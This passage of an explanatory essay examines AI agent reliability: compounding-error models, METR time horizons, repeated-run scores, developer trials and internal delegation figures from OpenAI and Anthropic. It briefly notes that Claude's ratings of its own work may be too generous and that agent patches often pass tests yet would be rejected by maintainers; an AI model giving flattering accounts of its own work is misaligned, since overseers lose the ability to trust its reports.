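The last column of the table follows from this. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, even though the improvement looks trivial on a test of short tasks. If developers halve the error rate every seven months, the feasible task length doubles over the same period. LeCun's formula is therefore compatible with the exponential growth that METR has measured.

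The answer also depends on what counts as a step. LeCun counted tokens, but most sentences have many acceptable wordings, so an unexpected token is often harmless. An agent's actions, such as running a command or sending an email, are a more sensible unit. Even then, how long a task takes a person doesn't determine how many steps an agent needs. METR finds that agents often write code in one go where a person would build it up bit by bit, so they take fewer actions and have fewer chances to go wrong.

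### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needed almost no skill to test whether the error rate stays constant. They gave a model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and didn't have to plan anything, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

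Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on.

The growing text might have been distracting the models, or their own earlier mistakes might have been leading them to make more. To separate these possible causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history a model saw so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost always right at that turn, so length alone did them little harm. As the share of wrong totals rose, their accuracy fell. A model that predicts text may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake, much as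 ReAct and Auto-GPT continued a run of repeated searches with one more.

This means that errors aren't independent, and it lowers the chance of success below *p*ⁿ. Larger models were no less prone to it. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve it, though removing the old history helped.

Models trained to reason at length didn't have the problem. At turn 100, Qwen3's reasoning versions were equally accurate whether their earlier answers had all been wrong or all been correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for success instead of the most likely continuation of the text, which is close to what Gwern expected from learning by acting. Or the models may have worked out each turn from scratch because the software removed their earlier reasoning.

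Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six.

| Reasoning model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

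The last column applies *p*ⁿ to the measured lengths. Adding numbers is much easier than most office work, but an 18-fold difference among four models released in 2025 is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what language models can do.

Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two models a chain of arithmetic steps, each multiplying the previous result by one number and adding another. The 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when another 24 steps followed. The drop was even larger for gpt-oss-20b, which Zhao tested with chains of 48 and 96 steps.

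Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Asking for more steps from the same lists had little effect. The finding comes from only two fairly small models, but it undermines a natural assumption of the compounding argument, that a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. An employer who tests an agent on each part of a job separately could overestimate how well it will do the whole job.

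### Errors that get repaired

The premise that nothing repairs a mistake is the weakest of the four. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objected that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of error then rises and falls again, which the formula doesn't allow. The podcaster Lex Fridman raised a similar possibility with LeCun in a 2024 interview. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption.

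Accounting for repair in the formula makes a large difference. If the agent catches and fixes a share *c* of its mistakes, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from *e* to *e* × (1 − *c*). With a 1% error rate and no repair, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time. With the same error rate but nine in ten mistakes repaired, it completes them 90% of the time.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme example. The agents wrote six billion tokens. Under LeCun's formula, they would have had an even chance of success only if they made one fatal error in about nine billion tokens, and no model is close to that accurate. They succeeded because Lean caught their invalid steps. Tests also catch errors in software projects, though less strictly.

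An agent can fix a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can still undo it. The agents on OSWorld 2.0 put little effort into finding their mistakes, and an email to the wrong customer can't be unsent. So errors can still compound in this kind of work, as much because of the work itself as because of the model.

This evidence contradicts the claim that unreliability is built into language models. Sinha and colleagues describe even the effect they discovered as an observation about current models, not an inherent property of their design. Reasoning models still write one token at a time, as the models of 2023 did, but companies have made them far more reliable without the new architecture LeCun thought necessary. Nobody has shown that the remaining errors can be eliminated, but people don't eliminate all of theirs either.

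### Ord's half-life model

We can estimate the lag from METR's results without counting steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon would be its half-life.

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task, even if the second day's work is no harder than the first.

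The model also converts between levels of reliability. The time horizon at success rate *p* is

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) ÷ ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 19 minutes and 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer adjustable parameter. The people METR timed did better on long tasks than the curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the curve would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at recovering from mistakes. But the averages combine people of different ability, and the strongest could account for most of the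 successes on long tasks.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably become less likely to fail as they go along. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task, and the rate fell for every model. For a given 50% horizon, a falling rate means that more of the failures come early, so agents are less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model implies.

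Zhao's paper shows that METR's curve can't settle this. Suppose some tasks are hard and some are easy, and each task has a constant failure rate. Attempts at the hard tasks tend to fail early, so most of the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, and the average failure rate falls even though the rate for each task stays the same. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Repeated attempts at the same task offer another way to test whether the failure rate is constant within each task. If it is, succeeding four times in a row on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a similar four-hour task, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites a study of METR's runs in which it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Within Zhao's model, this would mean that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's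 revised view. But that conclusion assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as a short task, which was false for two models in Zhao's own experiments. For now, the half-life model is useful for converting between levels of reliability, but it may be wrong about why agents fail.

### The lag in months

If time horizons keep doubling, an agent's 99% horizon will eventually reach any length that its 50% horizon has already reached. The wait is the number of doublings between the two horizons multiplied by the doubling time. A 69-fold gap is about 6.1 doublings.

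| Success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Lag if horizons double every 3.6 months | Lag if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish work-week tasks about half the time. On the half-life model, it would have been 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Agents would become 99% reliable on work-week tasks in about July 2028 at the faster pace, or April 2030 at the slower one. Both dates assume that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one.

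In this table, as in Karpathy's march of nines, every additional nine takes the same length of time. Each one divides the horizon by about ten, which takes 3.3 doublings to make up, or 12 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. Karpathy estimated that Tesla went through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. If software agents improve at METR's recent pace, they are gaining nines about twice as fast as Tesla's cars did.

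Patel suggested a reason to expect this. Self-driving developers had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that the models supply without further work. He also thought failures in serious software work are about as harmful as failures in driving, since one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. But he agreed that digital work is far easier to change and spread than anything physical.

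### Measured at 80%, unknown at 99%

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. This is a little worse than the one-third ratio the half-life model predicts, though Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the result, because if a scoring mistake made 1% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 99%.

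Measuring high reliability also takes many runs. An agent that succeeds in 300 runs out of 300 could still have a failure rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. METR makes about 1,400 runs per model, but spreads them over tasks that range in length from seconds to many hours. It therefore has to estimate high reliability by extending a curve fitted mostly to middling success rates, and the choice of curve greatly affects the estimate. These are the estimates from different curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

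| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve, with the odds of success halving at each doubling of length | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Weibull curve with a falling failure rate (shape 0.6, typical of the agents Ord discusses) | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |

Ord notes that the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's actual data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. With the Weibull curve in this table, the lag between the 50% and 99% horizons is about ten doublings, or three years at the recent pace instead of 22 months.

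The curves could also be wrong in a more basic way. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. For an agent whose ability falls in that range, a small increase in the required success rate can cut the time horizon from half an hour to a couple of minutes. The ratio between two horizons then reflects the choice of tasks as well as the agent's reliability.

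### Running the same task again

A more direct way to test reliability is to give an agent the same task several times. TAU-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra released in June 2024, does this with simulated customers who want to change a booking or return a purchase. The agent has to follow the simulated business's rules and leave the database in the right state.

TAU-bench introduced a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the attempts. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%. TAU-bench then averages these estimates across tasks. Another score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer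 who can pick the best of several drafts, but not a customer whose refund request is handled only once.

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time may always complete the same 60% of tasks and always fail the rest. Its pass^8, the chance that it completes a task on all eight attempts, is then also 60%. If it instead has a 60% chance on every task, its pass^8 is under 2%. GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but had a pass^8 below 25%, so many of its successes were partly luck.

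On METR's software tasks, an agent's results are more consistent. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Most failures there seem to come from the agent lacking something the task needs rather than from occasional slips, and a better model can supply what is missing.

Agents' reliability lags behind their capability. They can do many tasks that they can't do every time, and METR's time horizons shrink by a factor of at least four when it requires 80% success instead of 50%. How much this lag matters depends on who checks the work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone. The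 lag is therefore part of the gap between tools and agents, because a tool's user can catch its failures.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Narayanan, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA's 165 validation questions and 26 of TAU-bench's airline tasks, leaving out 24 that other researchers had found to contain errors. They ran each model on every task five times under the same conditions. They also tested the models with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that failed one time in five, and had them rate their confidence in each result.

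The group calculated 12 measures of reliability from these runs. The overall score averages consistency from run to run, robustness to changed conditions, and how well a model's confidence matches its results. That score improved only slightly over two years, with moderate gains on TAU-bench and barely any on GAIA.

Some parts of the score improved and others did not. Recent models are noticeably better at judging how likely they are to be right overall. On GAIA, though, they are no better at telling which of their answers are wrong, and some are worse. Most models coped well with broken tools, but merely rewording the request still made many of them do worse. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to attempt a task. Newer models broke the rules of the airline test less often, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common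 violation.

These results don't mean that agents fail as often as they did in 2024, because the group designed its measures to be separate from accuracy. It scores consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so a task that an agent always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Suppose an old agent always does 20% of its tasks, sometimes does another 20%, and never does the remaining 60%. A new agent always does 70%, sometimes does 20%, and never does 10%. If the uncertain tasks have the same success rates, the two agents get the same consistency score, even though the new one reliably does three and a half times as many tasks.

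METR's horizons combine ability and reliability in one measure. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. The figures for leading models since then are less encouraging. Those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo, and those for Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, before it corrected its curve fitting.

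| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 |

The 50% horizon grew about 15-fold in a year and the 80% horizon about fourfold. Much of the apparent widening between them comes from Opus 4.6. Cotra gives a wide interval for its 50% horizon, starting at 5.3 hours. At that lower end, its 50% horizon would be about 5 times its 80% horizon, much the same ratio as for GPT-5. Ord noticed the same pattern in Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon.

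In the table, agents went from completing one-hour tasks 50% of the time in February 2025 to 80% of the time in February 2026, a lag of roughly a year. Under the half-life model, the lag would be 11 months if the 50% horizon doubled every seven months, and six months at the recent pace. So faster growth in the 50% horizon hadn't yet shortened the lag, at least for one-hour tasks.

The claim that the lag isn't shrinking therefore has some support if it means that reliability has improved no faster than ability. But the 80% horizon quadrupled that year, so the claim is wrong if it means that agents aren't becoming more reliable at a given job. Karpathy and Kapoor cared about reliability of 99% or better, and METR has never measured a 99% horizon for any model, so there is no trend to judge at that standard.

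## 2025 and 2026: from test scores to work handed over

Employers give agents work without waiting for a measured 99% horizon. They mostly want to know whether handing over a task saves time, counting the time spent writing instructions, checking the result and fixing mistakes. Benchmarks leave most of that out. Since 2025, several studies have tried to measure it in open-source software, freelance work and the AI companies themselves.

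### Developers with and without AI

In July 2025 METR published a randomized trial with 16 developers, each of whom had worked for years on a large open-source project. They listed 246 jobs they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The jobs took about two hours on average, and a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

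The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The trial measured people working with an assistant, so it doesn't show how an agent would have done alone, but it gives some idea of how much work checking takes. The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and reading and correcting them took time. They also knew their projects so well that they could do the work quickly themselves, which left little time to save.

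METR began a follow-up the next month, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, jobs now seemed to take the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but that the study's method had stopped working. Some developers refused to take part, or held back jobs they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to work without it. The jobs left in the study were therefore the ones where AI helped least. Others ran several agents at once, so the time they spent on one job no longer measured how much work it took.

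The refusals show that developers wanted to hand work over to AI. But their preferences are weak evidence of how much time they save, because developers in the first trial had been wrong about their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids both problems by giving everyone AI and the same task. METR randomly assigned participants Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up between models released less than four months apart. This was a pilot on a single task, and the task had a measurable goal, which made it the kind of work that suits agents best. Because the study compares two models, it doesn't show how much time either saves over working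 without AI.

### Patches that pass the tests

The maintainers who decide what goes into a project want more than passing tests. The code should also be readable, fit the rest of the project and break nothing the tests don't cover. METR measured the difference in a March 2026 note, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging means accepting it.)

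METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 patches that agents had written. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted, and they approved only 68%. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests. On average, the share of agent patches they would merge was about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

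A rejected patch may still be useful. A human contributor would normally get comments, make changes and try again, but the agents had no chance to do so. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The study shows that a project using agents of that period could not have replaced its reviewers with its tests, because a maintainer had to read every patch to find the half that were acceptable.

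### Freelance projects from start to finish

Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test agents on whole paid projects. It contains 240 that freelancers had already completed, including product animations, architectural plans, data analysis and small games. The median project took the freelancer 11½ hours and cost $200. The agent received the client's brief and files. Human judges then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

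The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. The most common failure was poor-quality work, followed by incomplete work and damaged or unusable files. In early 2026 the best scores were still below 5%, including 3.75% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.5 had a software time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. If an agent's odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, that would suggest a success rate of about a third on an 11½-hour job. The actual scores were lower partly because much of the work involves video, 3D models or drawings, which an agent has to look at to judge, and a client won't accept an animation that is only half good. These scores predate Claude Mythos Preview and later models, so they show how far software horizons overstated agents' ability to do other work at that time, but not how capable agents were by December 2026.

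### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

The most detailed figures on real assignments come from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* came out on 6 September 2026. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November.

The September figures come from an AI classifier that read records of researchers' sessions with coding agents. It estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Both measures are therefore a model's judgements, whereas METR would time a person and use an automatic test. The advantage is that these were tasks the researchers wanted done.

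EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results, for which OpenAI used an updated method. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

We can turn these percentages into rough time horizons by drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the middle of the two bands.

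| Month (2026) | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved. It is also much less certain, because it depends on short tasks that neither band covers. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

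Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A change in what researchers delegate can therefore raise the average even if the agents don't improve. For example, if agents did only these two kinds of task, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the work would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%.

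Something like this probably did happen. In the September report, OpenAI found that monitoring and technical help had grown especially noticeably since January, when most agent use was for writing code. But it also found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate and hide some improvement. OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not isolate changes in ability.

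Success without help is a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents that succeeded alone 35% of the time would have succeeded at least 70% of the time with occasional steering. A researcher who checks the agent's work twice in an afternoon still saves most of the afternoon. A system that needs this help is still an agent by the definition used here.

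In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so the claim doesn't imply that it can reliably finish such tasks unaided, and is compatible with a 35% unaided success rate on tasks of less than a day.

The amount of work going to agents has grown much faster than their success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, compared with just over $600 in mid-August, according to the September report. Running time and spending measure effort, and both increase even when an agent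 makes no progress.

### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI. In one example, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

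The estimate weights each task by how long it would take a person, so a two-day job counts as much as sixteen one-hour jobs. The 26% is therefore a share of the work, and the share of tasks could be larger or smaller. The estimate also relies partly on ratings by Claude, which may be too generous about Claude's work.

Anthropic's 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI measures how many of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate succeeded, while Anthropic measures how much of all the work Claude mostly did. A company could score 90% on the first measure and 5% on the second if its staff delegated only a few easy jobs. Anthropic's measure is more relevant to when people hand over real work, and a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is very fast. But the 26% doesn't show how much supervision remained, which could be anything from a quick approval to a day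 of corrections.

In an 11-week investigation described in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR staff looked for the effects of this work in Anthropic's results. They examined data on models, computing and employees, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

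Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it thought the evidence could help competitors. The result also concerns how fast models improve on tests rather than how much work agents finish.

A forum user argued in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI's November figures count against METR's conclusion. The user reasoned that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so its researchers should have seen a similar benefit. Their use of agents had grown about tenfold since July and the amount of code per person had risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is a reasonable point about code, which is easy to produce in bulk, but it is weaker evidence about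 research, because experiments need computing power, which agents can't increase. Researchers could also make faster progress by choosing better experiments, without running more of them.

### Naam's ratios, worked through

The November dispute over time horizons began with an essay in which Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, compared these company figures with forecasts. He took the internal figures from OpenAI's November report and from data Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. His earlier *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) had argued against expecting a sudden takeoff.

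The essay gives several pairs of ratios, including one for the 2025 forecast AI 2027. The two pairs based on benchmark scores measure different things. The larger pair starts from the best 80% horizon of any model on 1 September 2026. METR had not measured this horizon, so Naam estimated it from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index as 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies figures of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively.

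The smaller pair of ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, comes from comparing each company's work with an estimate for the same models. Multiplying these ratios by the internal horizons (an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, according to Faisal) gives the horizons that the index would predict.

| | Internal 80% horizon | Ratio | Horizon implied by the index |
|---|---|---|---|
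| OpenAI, against the best model anywhere | 12 minutes | 133 | 26.7 hours |
| Google, against the best model anywhere | 9 minutes | 177 | 26.7 hours |
| OpenAI, same models | 16 minutes | 33 | about 9 hours |
| Google, same models | 9 minutes | 41 | about 6 hours |

The OpenAI ratio falls from 133 to 33 mainly because the estimated horizon falls from 26.7 hours to about nine. Part of the larger gap therefore comes from the distance between OpenAI's models and the best model in the world, not from messy work. In an addendum, Naam considered the objection that Anthropic might be far ahead. That would affect the ratio of 133, but the ratio of 33 already accounts for it.

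Another objection was that the index may be the wrong measure. Its scores have to be converted into hours, and because horizons grow exponentially, a small error in the score becomes a large error in hours. METR's own results put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week at 50% success. For most models METR has measured, the 80% horizon is a quarter to a fifth of the 50% horizon, which would be eight to ten hours here. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would be surprisingly close to the 50% horizon, so the index probably overstated it, and the nine hours behind the smaller ratio look about right.

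Critics also pointed out that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow, or for the cause of a fault that has since disappeared. METR removes such tasks from its tests when it finds them, but a company's records include them. They particularly distort results at the 80% success threshold, because an agent that can't pass 15% of the tasks at any length has to pass 94% of the rest to reach it.

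OpenAI's two bands give an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible, an invented figure. The October success rates on the possible tasks would then be 54% and 41%, and the implied 80% horizon would have doubled from about 17 minutes in March to 34 in October, instead of rising from 13 to 16. Impossible tasks could therefore explain some of the slow growth that Naam found, as well as some of the gap.

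Other replies concerned what people choose to delegate. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas researchers give an agent whatever seems worth trying, which may include harder tasks of the same length as agents improve. If researchers also fold simple half-hour jobs into larger requests, the short tasks left in the records would be unusually awkward, and success on them would look low. But researchers may also keep the hardest work for themselves, which would make success look high. Neither company's published figures show which effect is larger.

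The difference between contractors and insiders could account for a factor of 5 to 18, if OpenAI's classifier estimated task lengths for experienced staff. Together with the impossible tasks, it could account for a factor of 10 to 36. A factor of 36 would close the gap entirely, while a factor of 10 would leave agents' horizons on real work at about a third of what the benchmarks imply. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as the length of job that an agent can do unsupervised in an office. The claim that benchmarks overstate ability by a factor of 33 or more is much less secure, because it depends on making no correction for who would do the work.

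According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged in its November report that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original, more easily verified tasks. The dispute is mostly about how much of this gap comes from the agents and how much from the way people assign and count the tasks.

### Tasks that call for judgement

In its November update, METR added some tasks whose results no program can check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the proposals and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

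The models had improved, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while a year earlier the models had been "clearly below the bar". METR evidently expects more of an evaluation it would use than of one that passes its bar, so an agent can improve a lot on that scale before anyone gives it the job.

Kinniment and colleagues included only a few tasks like these, too few to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of them, told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are harder to study and especially hard to quantify. Experts have to read each attempt and may disagree about it, and it may take years to learn whether a choice of research direction was right. Training on such tasks is also difficult, because a company can't have an expert assess thousands of attempts.

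Ten days before METR's update, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations, more than capability, will determine how soon it has large effects. Kapoor welcomed METR's judgement tasks and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

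There is good evidence of a large gap between benchmark performance and real work, and weaker evidence that it is growing. Over the seven months from March to October, horizons doubling at METR's recent pace would have grown almost fourfold, while OpenAI's internal 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. The gap would then have widened by about half, a modest change that may come partly from the changing mix of tasks. Most of OpenAI's tasks are still coding and monitoring, so they are weak evidence about the most open-ended work. Models have moved closer to the human standard in designing evaluations, but nobody knows how much more they must improve to get from "borderline" to useful.

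### Failure, checking and slow organisations

People may keep work away from agents because the agents fail, because checking their work takes too long, or because the organisation hasn't adjusted. These causes look the same in adoption statistics but have different remedies. A better model deals with the first but may not help with the other two.

For some work, failure is plainly the main reason people didn't hand it over entirely. Agents failed three times out of four when writing code for running models, and changing office habits wouldn't have made that a good task to hand over entirely. The same goes for METR's evaluation designs and most of the freelance projects. Outright failure matters much less in monitoring training runs or troubleshooting. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, and attendance fell at other teams' office hours, because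 agents were handling much of that work.

The cost of checking determines whether an agent that fails half the time is still worth using. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and it takes *c* hours to write the instructions and check the result. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task. Delegating saves time when

*p* × *T* > *c*.

At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, handing a three-hour task to an agent saves time only if instructions and checking take less than 41 minutes. At October's 46%, the limit is 83 minutes. If instructions and checking take an hour, a researcher would have lost about 19 minutes per task in March and saved about 23 in October. Small gains in reliability can therefore turn a tool that people try and abandon into one they use all day, which may partly explain why agent use at OpenAI grew so much faster than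 success rates.

This assumes that the check catches every failure. The merge study suggests that automatic tests alone miss many, and thorough human review takes longer. OpenAI ran into this problem after it released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in an argument that other work depended on, and revised 14 more, The Rundown AI reports. Researchers interviewed at OpenAI also complained about "AI slop". Agents can now produce drafts faster than people can read them, so review makes up a growing share of the remaining human work. This is Gwern's argument about slow overseers, and the burden of review will tempt people to drop checks where mistakes do serious harm.

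Slow organisations are harder to see in these figures, because most come from companies that build agents and want to use them. Even at those companies, habits varied widely. In September, Fortune (2026) described a few OpenAI users as comfortable running many agents and said most used them more sparingly and hesitantly. A month later, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 of agent time a day, almost ten times the median. Differences between their jobs must explain some of that gap, but colleagues with access to the same models were clearly at different stages of learning what to delegate.

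Median use at OpenAI roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October, though more expensive models account for some of the rise. This kind of delay can therefore be short where people have the tools, the skills and permission to experiment. A hospital or a bank would also have to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, give it access to old systems, and satisfy its lawyers and regulators. United's restrictions on booking agents caused a delay that a more capable agent would not have removed.

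People have also kept some work for themselves on purpose. At OpenAI they still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and in August high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. That share could understate the agents' influence, because planning takes few words, but it fits Drexler's expectation that leaders would delegate tactics well before strategy. We can't tell from it whether agents would plan badly or people don't want to let them try. METR's evaluation-design task suggests that, in late 2026, agents' judgement was still poor enough to justify leaving such decisions to people.

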